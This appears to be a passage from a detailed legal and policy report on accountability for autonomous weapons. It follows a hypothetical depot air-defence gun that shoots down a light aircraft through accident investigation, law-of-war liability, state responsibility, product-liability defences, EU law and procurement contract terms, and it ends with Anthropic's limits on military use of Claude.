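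The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on immediate treaty negotiations, noting that 163 states had called for them at the UN General Assembly. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. It would also restrict the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are military however they are used (ICRC, 2026). An attack drone built for war would qualify, but a hobby drone carrying a grenade might not, because only its use makes it military. The rule could therefore spare hobby pilots but leave the depot's guards exposed to a common kind of attack.

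Russia's claim that autonomous weapons could reduce harm may be true of some of them, but it is a claim about error rates, which a state can support only by testing the weapons and sharing the results. Treaty supporters have a related problem, because a ban on unpredictable weapons needs a test for predictability, and the trial of the depot gun shows how much data it takes to establish even one modest error rate. The landmine rules in the same Convention set a failure rate for manufacturers without specifying how to prove it. The new group therefore has a precedent for setting a number, but also a reason to specify how to prove that a weapon meets it. The group's forum decides by consensus, so a single state can block a binding protocol.

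## Investigating an accident and judging it under the law of war

Suppose the depot gun has passed its tests and its legal review, and its army is now at war with a neighbouring state. A light aircraft carrying a pilot and a passenger strays towards the depot, and the software classifies it as an attacking drone. The operator has six seconds to veto the shot but needs ten, so the gun fires and kills both people. The neighbouring state alleges a war crime, while the army says it was an accident. To judge between these claims, investigators need records that exist only if the gun's designers planned for them.

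### Records that explain a shot

| Record | What it can settle | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera data from the minutes before the shot | What the sensors detected | The gun stores only the label "drone" |
| Exact software version, including the network's weights | Whether the same data produce the same mistake again | An update overwrites the old version |
| Settings, with the time and author of each change | Who made the gun more likely to fire | The log stores only the current settings |
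| The operator's screen, alerts and button presses | Whether the operator could have stopped the shot | The log stores only "no veto" |
| Equipment faults | Whether a missing radio reply meant anything | The log treats "no reply" and "radio broken" alike |

Recording all the sensor data requires little storage. If the radar and camera produce 5 megabytes a second, a full day takes 5 × 86,400 = 432,000 megabytes, or 432 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. A continuous record also includes near misses, such as a light aircraft that scored just below the threshold the week before the accident.

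The clocks used to timestamp the logs have to agree. Suppose the operator pressed "hold" one second before the shot, but the cabin clock ran two seconds ahead of the one that timed the shot. The log would show the press one second after the shot, and an investigator would blame the operator for reacting too slowly when the "hold" button was actually broken.

With a trained network, investigators can replay the recorded data through the same version of the software and change one thing at a time. If the score falls below the threshold when they remove the glare of the evening sun, they have found a condition that contributed to the mistake. They will then know what to test next, although they still won't have a faulty rule to correct.

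Soldiers must also be willing to leave the recorder on, and American Patriot units in 1991 were not. To encourage this, the depot gun's recorder should run on separate hardware that cannot interrupt the gun. Officers may also worry that an enemy who captures the recorder will learn the firing threshold. That risk is a weak reason to keep no records, and encryption reduces it.

*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* proposes asking whether using a given technology will make people across the organisation more or less accountable. An autonomous gun that keeps a full record could allow more accountability than a soldier with a rifle, who leaves investigators little besides his own memory. Without a recorder, the gun would allow less, because investigators could not question it as they could the soldier.

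### Military and civil inquiries

Civil air accident investigators work under Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Their only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and courts deal with blame separately. Witnesses have more reason to be frank with an investigator who is not deciding whether to punish them. The states where manufacturers designed and built the aircraft may send representatives, and investigators normally publish their report.

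Officers from the service that fired the weapon usually conduct the military inquiry, and their findings often lead to discipline. Some forces separate safety investigations from legal ones. After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force holds one of each, and it can promise witnesses confidentiality in the safety investigation. This helps witnesses speak frankly, but neither investigation is independent, since both boards answer to the Air Force.

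Earlier accidents suggest why investigators should be independent. The Navy's report on the Vincennes left out the manufacturer, whereas the auditors who explained the Dhahran failure worked for Congress. Two cases cannot prove that outsiders investigate better, and those auditors relied heavily on what Army officials told them. But an investigator whose own service wrote the system's requirements has an obvious reason to limit the inquiry to the crew's actions.

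The light aircraft was civilian, so civil investigators might also take part, but their involvement would not guarantee a full account. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's civil investigators reported that the unit had not realigned its radar after moving, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees, and that its operator mistook the airliner for a threat. Canada's Transportation Safety Board said the report explained what had happened but not why. A civil inquiry into the depot gun would also fail to explain why the accident happened unless the army gave investigators its logs and let them question the people who chose the settings.

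### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only combatants, civilians who are taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. The light aircraft was none of these. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that Britain accepts this presumption only where "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and only if the presumption does not override the duty to protect troops.

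The gun's makers can come close to putting a number on the doubt about a target, which a guard with a rifle cannot do. At setting B, about one engagement in nine is wrong, and the share is probably higher among objects that score just above the threshold. No treaty states whether a one-in-nine chance of error amounts to substantial doubt. Lawyers have never had to answer that question about a soldier, but they will find it hard to avoid once armies keep the scores.

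The rule of proportionality covers incidental harm, so it protects villagers under the falling wreckage better than it protects the pilot, whose aircraft the gun attacked directly. A lawyer could still apply the rule to the decision to switch the gun on. At the buyer's limit of one injury in 100 years, the chance that a wrong engagement hurts somebody on a given day is about 1 in 36,500, while the gun stops a hostile drone every four or five days. Almost any commander could justify switching it on at those rates, so the rule gives little protection to the victims of a rare error.

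Most of the legal argument would concern precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. The operator could not check the aircraft in six seconds, but the commander had days in which he could have read the test report, asked air traffic controllers about local flights, warned pilots to stay away, or required the operator's approval for anything larger than a drone.

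A longer-range radar would have given the operator the four extra seconds needed, but only the buyer could have ordered one. Procurement officials rarely plan or decide on a particular attack, so the duty to take precautions binds them weakly if at all. The law's most detailed rules apply to the people who do plan or decide on attacks, when they have the fewest options left for preventing an accident.

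### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Suppose the commander did all of this and the gun shot the aircraft down anyway. Pacholska examines a similar case, in which an automated gun guards a military base near a front line. Villagers fleeing an attack at night carry machetes for protection and do not respond to warnings. In one version, sentries confirm that the group looks hostile and the commander authorises the gun to fire. In the other, the gun fires without human approval. In both versions the gun attacks civilians by mistake, and Pacholska finds that lawyers have paid surprisingly little attention to whether such a mistake breaks the rule of distinction.

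Some argue that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the law of war, and note that states often compensate victims without admitting legal responsibility. Pacholska calls this argument feeble, because states pay for obvious violations in the same way. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military's inquiry found breaches of the rules on both precautions and distinction. The United States made condolence payments and disciplined 16 people, but it charged nobody with a crime because it judged the attack unintentional.

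Other scholars think the rule is objective, so an attack on civilians breaks it whatever the attacker believed. They point out that the treaty uses the word "wilfully" to define the serious crime of attacking civilians but not in the basic rule. The wording favours this view, but under it a state would break the law through errors that nobody could have avoided, which governments have been reluctant to accept.

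With an autonomous weapon, it is also unclear whose belief has to be reasonable. Nobody at the depot formed a considered view of the aircraft. The commander believed that the gun was reliable, so a court would have to examine the evidence for that belief. His trust was reasonable if the gun stood at an inland site like those in the trial of 30,000 harmless objects, but not if he had moved it to the coast.

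Whether a mistake excuses an attacker also depends on whether the attacker had a legal right to fight. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people. It held that they would be guilty even if they had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, because they had no legal right to take part in the war. Members of regular armed forces have that right, so the depot gun's crew would be in a much stronger position.

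### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

A state can break the law of war without anyone committing a war crime, because a crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Additional Protocol I makes it a crime to attack civilians "wilfully". The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol counts recklessness as wilful, but not ordinary negligence. A person is reckless if they accept the possibility of a result without being certain of it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view.

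The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to cause the result or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Many lawyers read this as excluding recklessness. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, treats wilful action as covering intent and recklessness. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, writes that crimes of this kind require direct intent, though she expects a shift towards standards based on knowledge and risk. A commander could therefore be convicted by one court and acquitted by another on the same facts.

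Error rates make this harder. Suppose a commander knowingly runs the gun at setting A without a second check, where it injures somebody about 0.99 times a year. The chance of an injury is about 0.3 per cent on any one day, 63 per cent over a year and more than 99.99 per cent over ten years. He took a small risk if his act is switching the gun on tonight, but if it is keeping the gun in service for a decade, he knew that injuries would occur in the ordinary course of events. No court has decided which description to use. A prosecutor would also have to show that he directed an attack at civilians, and his knowing that the weapon makes mistakes is not enough to prove that.

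In the original case, where nobody knew of a defect, the operator is the easiest to judge because he did not intend the shot and could not have stopped it in time.

The commander did not intend the harm either, but commanders can be guilty of crimes by their subordinates if they had effective control, knew or had reason to know, and failed to prevent or punish the crime. Crootof explains that this doctrine fits a gun badly because a machine cannot commit a crime for the commander to prevent, he cannot punish it, and he may be unable to stop it in time. The Yugoslavia tribunal also required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", and it is unclear what would count. An accident with one gun might put its commander on notice about that gun only, or every commander on notice about the whole model. An army that circulates accident reports therefore changes what its commanders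 have reason to know, and they would have a much weaker excuse after a second accident involving a light aircraft.

The programmer wrote the rule or trained the network that led to the deaths, perhaps years before the war. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), someone who causes an attack is legally responsible only if they acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. A programmer who deliberately made the gun shoot at civilian aircraft would clearly meet this test. One who chose poor training images would probably have been only careless, which is not a war crime under the main treaties.

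Some lawyers would lower the standard of fault. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands already allow prosecutions for war crimes committed through negligence. Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who buy a weapon would answer for objectively foreseeable failures in its review. This would cover the people who chose the depot gun's short-range radar, whom the rules on attacks mostly do not cover.

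Crootof argues against making negligence a crime because fatal accidents are so common in war that every commander would be a criminal. Prosecutors would have to choose among them, and their choices would look political. She also thinks it unjust to punish anyone for a machine's unpredictable actions. The worry about selective prosecution is serious, but "every commander" overstates it. A standard of gross negligence would cover far fewer people, and many countries already punish careless killing under ordinary criminal law. Armed forces can also discipline people whom no court would convict, as the US Navy did when it removed the captain of the Gettysburg.

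### If somebody hid a defect

In a variant of this case with one fact changed, an engineer at the manufacturer noticed during the trials that the software misidentified light aircraft as drones on 1 pass in 20 in low evening sun. He deleted those passes from the report to meet the delivery date.

| | Nobody knew of the defect | Only the engineer knew | The commander knew too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | No crime | No crime | No crime, unless he also knew |
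| Commander | No crime | No crime, unless he ignored signs of trouble | Probably a crime where recklessness is enough |
| Engineer | No crime | War crime doubtful, manslaughter or fraud possible | The same |
| State | Disputed if the mistake was reasonable | Possible breach if it failed to test or ask | Clear failure to take precautions |

If one light aircraft passes the depot every evening and conditions stay the same, the chance that the gun fires at at least one of them is about 79 per cent within a month (1 − 0.95³⁰) and about 99 per cent within three months. An engineer who knew about the daily flight could hardly claim to have accepted only a small risk.

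Yet he might still escape a war crimes conviction. Nobody at the depot knowingly directed an attack at civilians, so the crew committed no crime that he could have assisted. Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists must also act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, but his purpose was to meet a deadline. A prosecutor could argue that he committed the crime through innocent people, which the Statute allows, but would have to show that he controlled the attack. If he deleted the passes in peacetime, the court might find that the deletion had too little connection with the war. A national prosecutor who charged him with manslaughter or fraud would probably have a better chance.

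If the commander received the engineer's warning, told nobody and kept the gun on when he could have switched it off at sunset, the case is close to one that Crootof calls easy: the reckless use of a weapon that cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Bo expects prosecutions to concern such omissions increasingly often, since people who only supervise a weapon mostly cause harm by failing to act.

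Each answer depends on proving who knew what, and when. Investigators could recover the deleted passes only if the raw trial data survived somewhere the engineer could not access, so the buyer should keep its own copy from the first day of testing.

### What the state answers for

A state acts through people and is responsible for what its armed forces do in their official role. Crootof thinks this alone makes a state responsible for the weapons it fields. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, is more careful, because the law attributes human conduct to states and has no category for conduct by machines. When an air defence system runs in automatic mode, its operator may have so little influence that his conduct does not explain the harm. She therefore traces the harm to the officials who decided to deploy and activate the system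 and who set its limits. The depot gun's state would be responsible for those decisions even if the operator was helpless.

Pacholska and Boutin, who examine this most closely, disagree only about machines that do not yet exist. Pacholska suggests treating a weapon that could rewrite its own rules beyond any framework its makers had set as an agent of the state. Boutin acknowledges that this would solve the problem but warns that it would support the idea that machines have moral agency or legal personality.

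Attribution is therefore the easy part of establishing state responsibility. The state must also have broken a rule, although nobody has to prove that it was at fault. If a reasonable mistake does not violate the principle of distinction, and the army took every feasible precaution, the state owes the families of the pilot and passenger nothing under the law of war.

Pacholska concludes that critics overstate the responsibility gap. She argues that the state stays responsible for an autonomous weapon's effects because a commander must always authorise its use in accordance with the law, and that any remaining difficulty comes from long-standing uncertainty about mistakes, not from AI. Her example supports this, because the legal question is the same whether a sentry or the software misjudges the villagers. But the example also shows that the gap existed before AI, which makes it no smaller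 for the families. An autonomous weapon may also widen the gap in practice by making a mistake harder to trace to a missed precaution.

Her distinction between kinds of failure matters to an investigator. She writes that a simple mechanical malfunction usually counts as *force majeure*, an event outside the state's control that excuses what would otherwise be a breach, but that an overlooked design failure could make the state responsible for an inadequate legal review. The state might have an excuse if a loose part had made the gun fire low, but it has none for a rule that treats every aircraft without a friendly signal as hostile. It would also have no excuse if the part had come loose because it neglected maintenance, since *force majeure* does not cover situations the state itself caused.

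A state can also break the law before anyone is hurt. Boutin argues that when a state develops or buys weapons, it must make sure they can comply with the law, and that it must test what it buys. Complexity, secrecy and wilful blindness are no excuse. In the hidden-defect case, the state could not simply blame the engineer if it had never asked for the raw results. A state responsible for a violation must also stop it and may have to guarantee that it will not happen again. An order to withdraw the gun until somebody corrects the software could matter more than any payment to everyone else who flies near the depot.

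### Crootof's war torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the person who caused it must pay, whether or not it was a crime. Crootof proposes an international equivalent, "war torts", for serious violations of the law of war, for which states must pay. She would hold states strictly liable for what autonomous weapons do, because these weapons are dangerous and partly unpredictable however carefully people use them. Victims' families would therefore not have to prove carelessness. The state could reduce its liability only by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

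Suppose a state must pay $1 million for each person its gun wrongly hurts. At setting B the gun makes an average of 0.099 such errors a year, which costs the state $99,000. The second check cuts this to $9,900, so the state saves money if the heat camera costs less than about $89,000 a year. If the state had to pay only when it was negligent, it could install a worse gun, show that it had followed normal practice, and pay nothing. Strict liability also gives the state a reason to consider whether it needs the gun at all.

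The incentive depends on the size of the payment. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American condolence payments were typically no more than $2,500 for a death. At that rate, the second check would save about $223 a year, too little to justify it financially.

One objection is that states will never agree. Crootof acknowledges that governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage and brought few into force, but she argues that states resist moral blame more than payment. The United States offered compensation soon after it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, and in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault. It also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. These payments show some willingness, but a state that pays voluntarily controls the amount and can stop.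 The shooting down of Flight 655 is also a doubtful example of an autonomous accident. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, but the Navy's inquiry found the system's data accurate.

The definition of a war tort raises a harder problem. If a war tort requires a violation, and a reasonable mistake is not a violation, then the scheme does not cover the light aircraft, even though it seems designed for such cases. Crootof closed this gap in a second article, published in 2022, which proposed that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts.

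Extending liability to all weapons would also remove an incentive to choose the more dangerous option. Suppose soldiers guarding the depot would hurt a bystander once in 50 years and the gun would do so once in 100. If the state compensates only the gun's victims, it pays more compensation when it makes the safer choice. But covering all weapons would make the scheme far more expensive and less likely to win support.

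Others object that a rich army could tolerate accidental killings because it can afford to pay for them. Crootof accepts that tort law puts a price on harm where criminal law prohibits it, and thinks a price suits weapons that are too useful to ban. She would keep prosecutions for people who act intentionally or recklessly. But a state that paid without investigating why the gun fired could repeat the accident.

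### Do human mistakes go unpunished too?

Kevin Jon Heller (2023), an international lawyer who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, argues that a gap in accountability counts against these weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists for soldiers. A soldier commits no war crime if he destroys a civilian vehicle that he honestly mistakes for a tank, or if his normally reliable missile goes astray. Heller expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, and therefore expects fewer unpunished deaths.

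The comparison depends on whether one counts the number of victims without a conviction or their share of all victims. Over a century, soldiers at the depot would hurt two bystanders and the gun would hurt one. Suppose courts could convict a careless soldier in a quarter of cases, but could convict nobody when the gun hurts someone. The soldiers would leave 1.5 victims without a conviction and the gun would leave one, so Heller is right about the number. But the share would rise from 75 per cent with soldiers to 100 per cent with the gun. Someone who values trials because they protect people should prefer the gun, while someone who thinks each victim is owed a finding of responsibility may not.

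Bo replied to Heller in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2025. She agrees that the law already leaves a gap for mistakes in war, but denies that anyone has to accept it. She cites the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how, when civilians die, a commander can blame the casualty estimate while the analyst who wrote it blames the commander, and everyone involved feels innocent. In her view, calling something a "mistake" can hide failures across a whole organisation.

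Bo also objects to setting human error against machine error, because the two are linked. With the light aircraft, for example, the buyer chose a short-range radar, an engineer chose the images, the commander asked nobody about local flights, and the operator had too little time. Calling the result a machine error or a human error would be arbitrary. Citing Elish's research on aviation, Bo warns that courts may hold the nearest operator responsible. She wants lawyers to rethink who carries out an attack, what that person must have foreseen and how far back to trace its causes, but she mostly poses these questions rather than proposing new rules.

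Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that his test has never required a perfect machine. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks weapons may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in crowded cities. Bo objects that nobody has good figures on human error. Heller replies that psychologists have studied how people decide under pressure and that armies know how accurately soldiers shoot. Neither kind of evidence shows how often a guard would mistake a light aircraft for a drone, a figure his test needs at the depot.

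The five topics Heller lists in his rejoinder do not include accountability. If the figures support his comparison, it is a good reason not to ban an autonomous gun merely because nobody goes to prison for its errors, but it is not a reason to leave the law as it is. A government could choose the gun because it kills fewer people than soldiers do and still make it an offence for a procurement official to ignore poor test results.

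## Claims against manufacturers and the terms of their contracts

The engineer who deleted the sunset results would probably escape a war crimes conviction, and his state may owe the families of the pilot and passenger nothing if the army made a reasonable mistake. The families could still sue the firm that built the depot gun. Under ordinary product liability law, a firm that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even to bystanders. But weapons makers have defences that most other firms lack, particularly in the United States, so a court may dismiss the claim before anyone examines how the gun worked.

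### What counts as a defect

American law generally recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, such as the loose part that made the gun fire low. The victim does not have to prove that anyone at the factory was careless. A design defect affects every copy of the product, and in many states the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The original "hold" button might qualify, since the engineers could have made it stop every engagement. A failure to warn means the seller did not tell users about a danger they had no reason to know of, such as software that misidentifies aircraft in low sun.

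Mistakes by recognition software fit these categories poorly. Every copy of the gun's software is identical, so a copy that misidentifies a light aircraft as a drone usually has no manufacturing defect. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) adds that civilian deaths do not necessarily indicate such a defect, because the weapon may have acted within the law of war or its programmer may not have foreseen the situation. Warnings are also of limited use, because the general danger of an autonomous weapon is obvious and its particular mistakes are hard to predict. The manufacturer would also give any warning to the army rather than to the pilot of the aircraft.

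The families would therefore mostly have to argue that the gun's design was defective. Suppose the gun ran at setting B without the heat camera, and their expert proposes adding it. On the earlier figures, the camera would spare one person about every 11 years but let four more hostile drones through each year. A jury would have to decide whether that trade-off was reasonable, and much of American law on military contractors is meant to keep such questions away from juries.

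### Following a claim to where it fails

Suppose the gun belongs to the US Army, an American firm built it, and it shot down the light aircraft during a war abroad. According to Human Rights Watch, the US military is immune from lawsuits over combat in wartime, acts in a foreign country, and policy decisions, which probably include the choice of a weapon. The families would therefore have to sue the firm instead of the army.

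The families then need evidence, but the army has the gun's logs, the firm has the training images, and both will probably resist handing them over. The families must also pay lawyers and technical experts for what could be years of work. Human Rights Watch thinks most victims would find this difficult even in a country with working courts, which people in a war zone may not have.

If the families obtain the records, the firm can argue that the gun was not defective. The buyer allowed it to engage one harmless object in 10,000, and the light aircraft may fall within that rate. A single accident cannot show whether the gun exceeded the rate, so the families would need the results for thousands of other objects.

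The firm's strongest protection is the government contractor defence, from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). The US Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* (2026) recounts the facts. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash in training, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The Court ruled that the manufacturer does not have to pay for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

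1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The government is immune when it uses its discretion to choose a design, and the Court did not want the same choice to reach a jury through a claim against the firm. The defence would protect the depot gun's manufacturer in some cases but not others:

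| Fault | Would the defence protect the firm? |
|---|---|
| The factory fits a part badly and the gun fires low | No, because the gun did not conform to its specification |
| The army orders the gun to fire on any slow object without a friendly signal | Probably, if the firm passed on the dangers it knew of |
| The specification says nothing about how "hold" works, and a programmer decides | Probably not, because the government did not choose the design |
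| An engineer finds that the software misreads light aircraft at sunset and deletes the results | Probably not, because the firm knew and gave no warning |

The government contractor defence may be weaker for trained software. In *Boyle*, the Court gave the example of a government that orders an air conditioner, specifying its cooling capacity but not how to build it. A victim could still sue over a missing safety feature, because the manufacturer could have added one without breaking the contract. An army that specifies an error rate and leaves the training to the firm is in a similar position. The firm would reply that officials reviewed the test results and approved that version of the software, and a court might accept a detailed review as approval of the design.

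The third condition gives firms a reason to pass on what they know, but not to find out more. For example, a firm that never tests its software at sunset won't know of any problems in those conditions to report.

The last obstacle comes from *Koohi v. United States* (1992), in which a federal appeals court dismissed claims by relatives of those killed on Iran Air 655 against both the government and manufacturers of the Aegis system. The government keeps its immunity for the "combatant activities" of its forces in wartime. The court took this to mean that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people targeted in an authorised attack, even if the forces chose the wrong target. It then refused to impose that duty on the manufacturers. The case therefore ended without a trial on whether Aegis was defectively designed.

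### What *Hencely* changes

In 2016 an Afghan Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American firm, detonated a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The blast killed five people and wounded 17. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had tried to question the bomber, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army put most of the blame on Fluor, which had let the bomber walk around unsupervised and borrow tools that he used to make the vest.

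Hencely sued Fluor for negligence. A federal appeals court threw out the case because Fluor was working under military command in a war, even though it had allegedly broken the military's instructions. On 22 April 2026 the US Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the interest in protecting military decisions can block a claim only if the conduct at issue "can reasonably be considered the military's own". He noted that Congress has explicitly protected some contractors, such as those that carried out atomic weapons tests, but has passed no such law for Fluor. The Court did not decide whether Fluor was negligent, so Hencely still has to prove his case.

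The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says the change replaces a blanket rule with an inquiry into specific conduct. If a badly fitted part caused the depot gun to kill somebody in a war zone, the manufacturer could no longer avoid liability simply because the death happened in a war. Human Rights Watch's 2015 statement that manufacturers are immune from claims over wartime acts is therefore now too broad. But the ruling leaves *Boyle* in place, so a manufacturer that built exactly what the army approved still has its defence.

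The effect on *Koohi*, which the majority did not discuss, is less clear. Thomas repeated that the combatant-activities exception does not itself apply to suits against contractors, which undercuts part of the reasoning in *Koohi*. But *Hencely* was about services at a base, and a weapons maker could argue that a suit over whom a gun killed would bring a court much closer to judging an attack. That argument is fairly strong if the army chose the firing threshold, but weak if the firm hid a defect, because in that case the army never decided to use a gun that mistook light aircraft for drones at sunset.

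### The case for protecting firms, and against

Justice Samuel Alito set out much of the case for protecting contractors in his *Hencely* dissent. Fluor planned to blame the military, which had cleared the bomber for work despite knowing about his Taliban past. A trial could therefore require commanders to defend wartime policy under cross-examination and hand over sensitive documents, and a jury might judge their decisions. The same could happen with the depot gun if the commander had moved it to the coast. The firm would blame the move, and the court would have to examine his reasons for it.

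Cost is another argument for protecting contractors from liability. The majority in *Boyle* expected contractors to pass the cost of judgments on to the government through higher prices. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that firms were likely to reconsider their risks and prices after *Hencely*. Some might stop bidding, which could leave troops without equipment they need. But if liability raises the price of a dangerous gun more than that of a safe one, the buyer has a reason to choose the safe one.

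One argument against protecting manufacturers from claims is that they trained the software and ran many of the trials, so they may be the only ones who can find a defect before someone dies. A manufacturer that never pays for accidents has little financial reason to look. Soldiers generally cannot sue their own government, so a contractor may be the only possible defendant. VFW (2026), an American veterans' organisation, welcomed *Hencely* as restoring a legal path for them.

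Practical barriers to winning a claim matter as much as legal ones. Suppose a successful claim costs the firm $5 million. If every victim won, adding the second check at setting B would save the firm an average of $445,500 a year per gun. If only one victim in 50 won, the saving would fall to $8,910, and a heat camera that cost $30,000 a year would no longer pay for itself.

A no-fault fund, like the war torts that Crootof proposes, would remove the need to prove a defect. Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it neither punishes anyone nor establishes who was responsible. That is true, but families who would otherwise receive nothing may reasonably prefer such a fund. Making manufacturers pay into it according to their guns' accident records would also give them some reason to prevent accidents.

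### European law

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes safety duties on high-risk AI systems, but it excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever built them. The same drone-recognition software could fall under the Act if a firm sold it to airports, and so could the depot gun if police borrowed it to guard a football stadium.

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024) has no general exclusion for military products. It applies to products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A manufacturer must pay for deaths and injuries caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. If the victim's claim is plausible, a court can order the firm to disclose evidence. If the firm fails to disclose it, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity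 makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that results from compliance with legal requirements. An army's purchase specification is probably not a legal requirement, so European firms may lack a defence as broad as *Boyle*. In theory, the families would therefore have a better chance against a European manufacturer.

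Victims would still face several problems. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and it is unclear how much safety a bystander is entitled to expect from a weapon. Victims can also establish a presumption of defect by showing that a product broke mandatory safety rules, but the AI Act excludes military systems and so sets no such rules for the gun. National secrecy laws may keep military logs out of court. The Directive also helps only if the law of an EU country governs the claim, which it may not if the gun killed someone outside the EU.

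### What a contract can require

A state that buys weapons can influence a manufacturer before any accident or lawsuit. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) write that the contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which risks and failures. They want states to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test protocols. A firm that knew these expectations from the start could build a heat camera into the gun instead of adding one later.

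They also warn that a state must verify the assurances it demands. To do so, it needs its own experts or trusted outside testers. In November 2025 Britain launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, developed with the company Advai, to evaluate AI models against Ministry of Defence benchmarks. Buyers can use the results to check suppliers' claims, but a benchmark recorded inland would not test how a system handles gulls on the coast.

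Faster procurement makes the wording of contracts more important. Britain's 2024 procurement model allows at most three years for digital programmes and five for equipment. By default, the ministry fields a minimum version first and improves it with experience. This is sensible for planning software, but people near a minimum version of the depot gun would be in danger while the firm learned from its mistakes. The contract should specify which protections the first version must have.

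Goussac and Boulanin think closer work with suppliers can help officials question whether they need a capability at all, but they also see a danger that industry will shape the requirements. The depot gun's manufacturer, for example, might persuade the army to set a maximum error rate that the company's existing software already meets.

The terms below are examples of what the buyer could demand.

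| Term | Possible requirement for the depot gun | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data and test results | The buyer receives the raw recordings of every trial each day, including abandoned trials | The firm calls a bad trial a rehearsal |
| Warranty | The firm retrains and retests the software at its own expense if the guns exceed the permitted error rate | The army does not record wrong engagements that hurt nobody |
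| Duty to report defects | The firm reports any fault that could endanger people within three days, including faults found by other customers | The firm avoids looking for faults |
| Payment tied to safety evidence | The buyer keeps back a fifth of the price until independent testers approve the gun | The firm makes the gun so cautious that too many drones get through |
| Export conditions | Foreign buyers may use the gun only at tested sites and must share accident reports | A rival sells a similar gun without conditions |

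A warranty on the error rate works better for a fleet than for one gun. At the permitted rate, a single gun averages about one wrong engagement a year, so three in a year could easily be bad luck. A hundred guns would average 99. If the warranty applied above 120 a year and errors were independent, a fleet at exactly the permitted rate would trigger it by chance in only about one year in 50. A fleet with twice that rate would trigger it nearly every year.

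Payment tied to a test needs similar care. If the firm received the last fifth of its payment only after an error-free trial of 30,000 harmless objects, even a gun with half the permitted error rate would usually fail. The firm could improve its chances by raising the threshold for firing, but this would put the guards in more danger. A better contract would use a larger trial that allows a few errors, and require the gun to stop a stated share of hostile drones.

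If the firm used the report without the sunset results to claim payment, the US government could sue under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly defrauds it. The families would get none of that money, but the threat of a suit may deter a firm that has little to fear from victims' claims.

A state that licenses exports can extend some of these terms to foreign buyers. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to assess whether weapons they export could be used in serious violations of the law of war. It has no specific provision on accidental error rates, so an exporting state would have to add its own requirement that the buyer test the gun under local conditions. Accident reports from abroad would also give the manufacturer more data on rare failures than one army could collect.

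### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Contracts can restrict the buyer too. The American company Anthropic makes Claude, an AI model that the Department of Defense began using in military operations in 2024, according to a court order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the company argued current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely on their own, and that it was also concerned about the effects of surveillance. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and argued that private companies should not dictate how the military conducts operations.

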